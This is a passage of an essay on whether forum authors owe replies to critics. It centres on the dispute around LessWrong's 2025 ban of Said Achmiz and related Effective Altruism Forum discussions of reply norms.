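If Tomas is right, everyone should put the claim at 0.4. Suppose Mara agrees with him and says so in the thread. The 200 readers who see her reply move to 0.4, but the other 800 stay at 0.8, so the average is still 0.72. If she puts the same two sentences at the top of the post, all future readers will see them. An author who mainly wants people to believe the claim has little to lose by leaving an objection unanswered in the comments, and a reader who sees only the post can't tell that this has happened.

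## The dispute over whether authors owe a reply

Authors can often leave an objection unanswered with little harm to their claims. LessWrong users have argued since the site's early years about whether authors should feel free to do this. In 2025 the argument contributed to Achmiz's ban.

### The ideal of a shared conversation

By 2016, many of LessWrong's writers had scattered to other sites. That year Anna Salamon, who has run the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, wrote an essay arguing that they needed a single shared conversation. In such a conversation, she wrote, people would read the same posts and build on arguments that others had already tested. When someone pointed out an apparent error, it would be "actually taken into account or else replied-to". Davis recalls in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* that Habryka called the essay very important to him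 when he set out his plans for the new LessWrong in 2017.

Salamon's wording allows an author not to reply. Mara could satisfy it by narrowing her conclusion in her next post, without writing to Tomas. Under the same wording, other people were also supposed to call her out if she kept writing as though Tomas had never commented.

An early LessWrong commenter believed that the site already had a strong norm of answering serious criticism, and that people were flouting it. The commenter compared an author who ignores a strong critique to an academic who never publishes a response to a paper attacking their methods, and thought that an academic who made a habit of this would quickly lose status and become irrelevant. The proposal was that authors should answer a critique if they privately think it is strong, instead of ignoring it to make it look weak, or if many people whose judgment they normally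 trust think it is strong. Nobody in the exchange wanted authors to answer everything.

The journal studies suggest this is too flattering to academics, who often leave serious criticism unanswered and whose careers show no clear damage from being criticised. It could still be a good norm for a forum. Its weakness is that only Mara knows whether she thinks Tomas's objection is strong, so the second test, about people she trusts, is more useful.

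### Achmiz on definitions and examples

In 2020 Achmiz asked Vaniver, a long-standing user, what the word "authentic" meant in one of Vaniver's posts. The question led to more than 130 comments, many of them about whether Achmiz should ask such questions in that way. Achmiz wrote that authors always have an obligation to answer simple requests to define a doubtful term or give examples of a supposed phenomenon, and that readers should take authors who don't answer to be ignorant. Habryka objected that many people lack the time or find such exchanges exhausting. Achmiz answered that those people shouldn't post on a discussion forum.

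Achmiz did not regard these requests as attacks. In his view, if a post is sound, the author supplies the example, perhaps adds it to the post, and everyone moves on, so only an author who can't supply one has anything to defend. He thought authors were obliged to answer for the same reason they are obliged to give evidence and correct factual errors, which is that people who do these things are more likely to reach the truth.

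Later that day he explained that the answer didn't have to be a comment in the thread. The author could give it in a later post or link to an earlier one. Someone else could also answer, as long as the author gave some sign of endorsing the answer.

The rule is most persuasive for examples, since an author who has one can supply it quickly. Definitions are harder to supply. Salamon pointed out in a 2026 reply to Davis that people make good use of concepts they can't build up from simpler parts. An experienced editor may reliably recognise a clumsy sentence without being able to define clumsiness.

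Salamon tentatively suggested that the trouble around Achmiz arose because he asked about such concepts the way a beginner might. The author would offer a rough description to help a beginner, then find a critic testing it as if it were a rigorous definition. If Achmiz had challenged the concept openly, the author could have admitted to having no definition and said that the concept was useful anyway. Salamon's experience of Achmiz was clearly positive, and she had found it helpful to imagine him reading her drafts.

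Vaniver did not take the original question as an attack, but found another reader's more specific criticism of the same gap more useful, and edited the post. In Vaniver's view, ignoring a question does an author little harm if everyone else knows the answer, and much more if other readers were wondering too. Vaniver also thinks authors should be free to reply that a concept is a prerequisite they won't explain, and readers can then think less of the post if it was unreasonable to expect them to know it.

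Another user rejected the idea that a silent author is ignorant, but thought readers should regard the post as less trustworthy. Habryka said he probably agreed, though he expected they would disagree about how much less. The two sides therefore differed partly in degree about what readers should conclude, and disagreed more about whether the author had done anything wrong.

### Habryka's case against a duty

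Habryka held that nobody on LessWrong has to answer anyone else's objections. He quoted several long-standing users who had said the same, and recalled that almost everyone had disagreed with an earlier commenter who insisted on such a duty. He said the expectation of a reply was users' main complaint about LessWrong in interviews.

Habryka also thought Achmiz's questions misled people about their purpose. He said that probably around a dozen authors had told him they took a question for curiosity and tried to be helpful, only to realise many comments later that Achmiz wanted them to defend their reasoning in public. He wanted critics to make clear whether they were curious or were asking for a defence. Achmiz replied that he couldn't know whether an author had anything to defend until he had asked.

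In 2020 Habryka said he was not arguing for a moderation policy and thought the matter should be left to the site's culture. Five years later, in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, he gave the issue as part of his reasoning for the ban. He argued that authors could not simply ignore Achmiz, because his questions implied that they owed him an answer. Moderators and authors had rejected this duty in a public thread, but most people had never read it. Habryka thought a note in the site's guidelines would change little, since each new question would imply the same duty and nobody could rebut it every time. The moderators had asked Achmiz to stop implying such a duty, and he had denied doing so.

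Salamon stated the problem clearly, on behalf of people she disagreed with about Achmiz. In her account, an author who doesn't want to seem unable to answer confident, plausible criticism, and whose favorite subjects often draw comments from Achmiz, can stop caring how it looks, answer many comments without learning much, or write less about those subjects. She thought a reasonable person could see all three as drawbacks.

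Davis answered that authors could already ban Achmiz from their own posts, and that eight had done so. Davis also thought it odd to argue that authors couldn't ignore Achmiz because he believed they had a duty to reply, since they were free to reject that belief. This misses part of Habryka's point, which is that an author who rejects the belief can still lose the respect of readers who share it. But banning Achmiz from a post would have stopped those readers from seeing new questions from him there. The option to ban him mainly failed to help authors who didn't know about it, and at least one commenter on Davis's post hadn't known.

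### Did Habryka misstate Achmiz's view?

Davis also accused Habryka of misleading readers about Achmiz's view of replies. The ban announcement quoted the 2020 comment at length but not the explanation Achmiz added the same day, though Davis concedes that a footnote linked to it. Habryka had already answered the explanation in 2020, writing that most of the alternatives to replying would take an author about as much effort as a reply. Davis's own summary of the explanation mentions that somebody else may answer but omits that the author has to endorse the answer.

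Davis has a stronger case about a 2023 comment. In it, Achmiz wrote that people should feel free to downvote and ignore any comment they didn't expect to be productive, including his own. But Habryka stated in his announcement that Achmiz did not consider ignoring him a valid option. Davis had pointed a moderator to the comment in July 2025, in the weeks before the ban.

According to Davis, the two comments are compatible because Achmiz thinks that simple requests for definitions and examples *are* productive. On that reading, Achmiz would still think that an author who ignored such a request had failed in a duty. Achmiz later restated his position to Davis in private, comparing the obligation to answer questions and criticism to the obligation not to lie about the facts, and saying that readers will rightly think less of authors who habitually fail in either. So Habryka described Achmiz's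 view of simple requests fairly, but he was wrong to present it as a view about all of Achmiz's comments. Quoting the 2023 comment would have prevented the mistake.

It is unclear whether any moderator has answered this charge. Vaniver, a board member of the organisation that runs LessWrong, replied to Davis at length, but mainly about the site's values. Another commenter, apparently a moderator, said they had only skimmed the post and didn't expect to say much more, because the moderators had already spent far too many hours on the subject.

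### A mild norm

People on the Effective Altruism Forum have had a calmer version of this argument. In *You don’t have to respond to every comment* (2022), Lizka, whose job included engaging with that forum, told authors that replying "should not be an obligation or even a strong norm". Lizka's reasons were that replying can be stressful, that it takes time from other work, and that sometimes people just don't want to. If authors feel bound to reply, some will waste their energy and others won't post at all. Lizka knew of someone who had agreed to pay their partner a fine for answering any comment in a post's first week.

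A commenter called Owen agreed that there should be no strong norm of replying, but wanted a mild one for substantive comments. He said that never replying is like giving a talk and taking no questions, which is sometimes the right decision, though it's better to make time for questions if you can. He worried that if everyone fully accepted silence and he couldn't answer a pointed question about one of his posts, readers might assume that he had a good answer and was just busy. The question would then lose its force unless someone turned it into a post of its own.

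Owen would accept "good point" or "I want to think more about that" as a response, so his norm would take little effort to follow, but Tomas's objection would still be unanswered.

Another commenter feared that even a mild norm of replying would do more harm than good. Will MacAskill, a philosopher prominent in the movement, had said that comments made posting there really uncomfortable, and had announced in his latest post that he wouldn't respond to any. Owen replied that he would typically prefer people to post half as much but engage properly with the comments. He wanted everyone to feel a little obligation and nobody to feel overwhelmed by it, but suspected that some people felt far too much and others none.

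That is hard to achieve with a general announcement, because the people who take it most seriously are likely to be those who already feel too obliged. A note from the author works better. One commenter suggested ending a post with a note that the author intends to read all the comments but may not answer them all. MacAskill had done something similar, and he did publish the post.

### Who creates the pressure?

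Duncan Sabien, who had withheld a post from LessWrong because of Achmiz, thinks it naive to tell authors that they can just ignore a comment. In *Obligated to Respond* (2025), he argued that ignoring a challenge harms the author, because some onlookers will decide that the author has no answer. A comment can also misread a post in a way that takes over the discussion, and if the author doesn't correct it, people who skim the page may think the post was about something else. The author can either spend an hour replying or accept the damage, and Sabien is annoyed when the person who forced this choice says "You could've just not responded!"

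Sabien doesn't object to all pressure on authors to reply. He sometimes thinks that an author *should* lose respect for not answering him. He asks commenters to admit when they are applying pressure, and to remove it when they don't intend it, which they can do in a few seconds by telling the author to feel free to skip the question.

Several readers said they never think less of people for not responding, and some said they were more likely to judge an author who responded angrily. One reader rarely noticed judging anyone for staying silent, but was more likely to believe that an author had made a mistake if the author didn't reply to criticism. An author who cares about the claim would still lose exactly what Sabien says authors lose. Sabien guessed that 10 to 30 percent of people who glance at an exchange will read something into a missing reply. He had no count to support this, and the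 readers who disagreed described only their own reactions.

Another commenter accepted that the pressure to reply exists but said this doesn't make it good. Norms fade when people ignore them, so someone who finds this one too strong has a reason to leave comments unanswered on purpose and accept some disapproval. A third thought that critics should make their point and trust the audience. If readers find a mistaken objection convincing, the author hasn't yet explained the idea well enough, and a critic who holds back to be kind leaves those readers confused.

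This last argument is a good reason to post the objection, but Tomas can post it and still honor Sabien's request. He could make his point about instructions in full and add that he doesn't expect Mara to have time to reply. Readers would lose nothing, and they would be a little less likely to take Mara's silence as defeat.

### A written rule

After the ban, one user proposed that LessWrong write a policy on what authors owe their commenters, as it had for AI-generated text. If LessWrong stated that nobody expects authors to respond, a critic could no longer tell the audience that a silent author had broken a rule. Anyone could link to the policy, and moderators could act against critics who kept claiming otherwise. The user thought that stating this would largely make it true, if most people liked the statement.

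Habryka had doubted that a note in the guidelines would help, because few people would read it. The user's proposal partly meets this objection, since a bystander can post a link under the comment that implies a duty to reply. The Effective Altruism Forum already has something close to this. Lizka invited authors who didn't want to engage with a comment to link to the post and say so, and that forum's guide to its norms also links to the post.

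The user admitted that a policy could not stop Achmiz from privately thinking that an author was ignorant. A policy could settle whether an author's silence breaks a rule, but readers would still have to decide what to infer from that silence about the claim.

### Whether authors owe a reason

Wei Dai raised a smaller duty in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion about Animal Charity Evaluators, which had called a critical post hostile and declined to engage further. One commenter thought it reasonable to judge the group for using the word "hostile", but said nobody should downvote or shame people for not wanting to take part in an online discussion. The commenter gave MIRI's silence on Christiano's takeoff arguments as an example, saying that people should change their minds because of the arguments, not because MIRI didn't respond.

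Dai pointed out that MIRI had given a short answer and had explained why it was not longer. Dai then asked whether the commenter would accept that organisations owe critics at least a reasonable explanation for not answering.

The commenter described a game instead of answering yes or no. Two organisations disagree, and each can argue in public or settle the matter privately. Each gets 2 if both keep it private and 1 if both go public. If only one goes public, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each organisation therefore does better by going public whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both go public than if they both keep it private. The commenter concluded that people who punish silence push everyone into wasteful public arguments.

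Dai objected that the game leaves out the audience, which may learn a lot from a public argument. Including the audience can reverse the result. If readers gain 3 from hearing both sides, the public argument is worth 5 in total, and the private settlement is worth 4. Dai also noted that Animal Charity Evaluators had not offered to talk to its critics privately.

The commenter eventually said that the real considerations were too complicated to explain in writing, and offered to continue offline. Dai replied that if there were so many considerations, they would sometimes favor penalising silence, so a blanket rule against penalising it could not be right. That seems correct, though the commenter's general case for tolerating silence would survive without the blanket rule.

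In the 2020 discussion on LessWrong, one user wanted to try a similar norm for individuals, who would have to say why they were ignoring something. Mara could tell Tomas in one sentence that she had read his objection and had no time to answer it this month. Readers would then know that she hadn't missed it, as with the one-click replies Dai once proposed. But they would find it hard to check her reason, and if twelve people had commented, she might need a single note for all of them. Giving a reason seems a small demand on an organisation with staff.

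### Questions of fact and questions of value

The evidence that expecting a reply drives authors away is weak. Habryka has not published the interviews he relied on. Davis collected public statements from several authors who disliked Achmiz's comments, including Elizabeth van Nostrand, who thought it would be good if he left. But most of these statements are about Achmiz's manner. One author complained of "a strong sense of sneer", which could put people off even on a site where nobody expected replies. Two of the others preferred remedies short of a site-wide ban, and one of them liked several of Achmiz's comments the following year. MacAskill's discomfort is more relevant, although it was about comments in general.

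Weakening the expectation that authors reply might also drive people away. Under *Banning Said Achmiz*, one user called the ban a critical step backwards and wrote that this would be their last disagreement with the moderators. Another said in 2026 that the site had become less useful since the ban, but was not sure the ban was the cause. On the other side, a user said they hardly took part any more in a different community, which they had liked for a decade, because Achmiz was active there. Like the authors' complaints, these reactions are more about one man's presence or absence than about a norm on replies.

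People also disagree about whether answering critics improves an author's work. Achmiz argued in 2020 that Yudkowsky wrote his best material while he was active on LessWrong, and that his writing became much worse after he left. Habryka replied that the later book *Inadequate Equilibria* was as good as the earlier work, though Yudkowsky had written it without any ongoing online discussion. Both judged one author's writing by taste, and Yudkowsky's subjects and energy had also changed over those years.

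LessWrong could test the first of these questions directly. It could add a line to a random half of new posts saying that nobody expects the author to answer comments, then compare how often the two groups of authors post again and how many substantive objections they answer. If the line kept more authors on the site but halved the number of answers, people could weigh one effect against the other.

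They would still have to decide whether better answers were worth having fewer posts. Owen would give up half the posts for better answers, but many readers would not. Vaniver described the dispute with Davis and Achmiz as being about how much weight to give an author's hurt feelings, and said the two gave them none. Davis denied giving them literally no weight, but wanted a culture that encourages people to welcome every correction, even when it is painful.

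A measurement seems unlikely to change Davis's or Habryka's position. Davis expected few users to leave if moderators told people with complaints to downvote and move on. But if people turned out to be unable to learn to take criticism well, Davis would conclude that humanity was doomed, not that the ideal was wrong. Habryka said he would have banned Achmiz even if no prominent author had complained, because he had seen enough of the comments himself. An experiment would be more useful to someone like Owen, who wanted some norm of replying but thought the existing one might be too strong or too weak.
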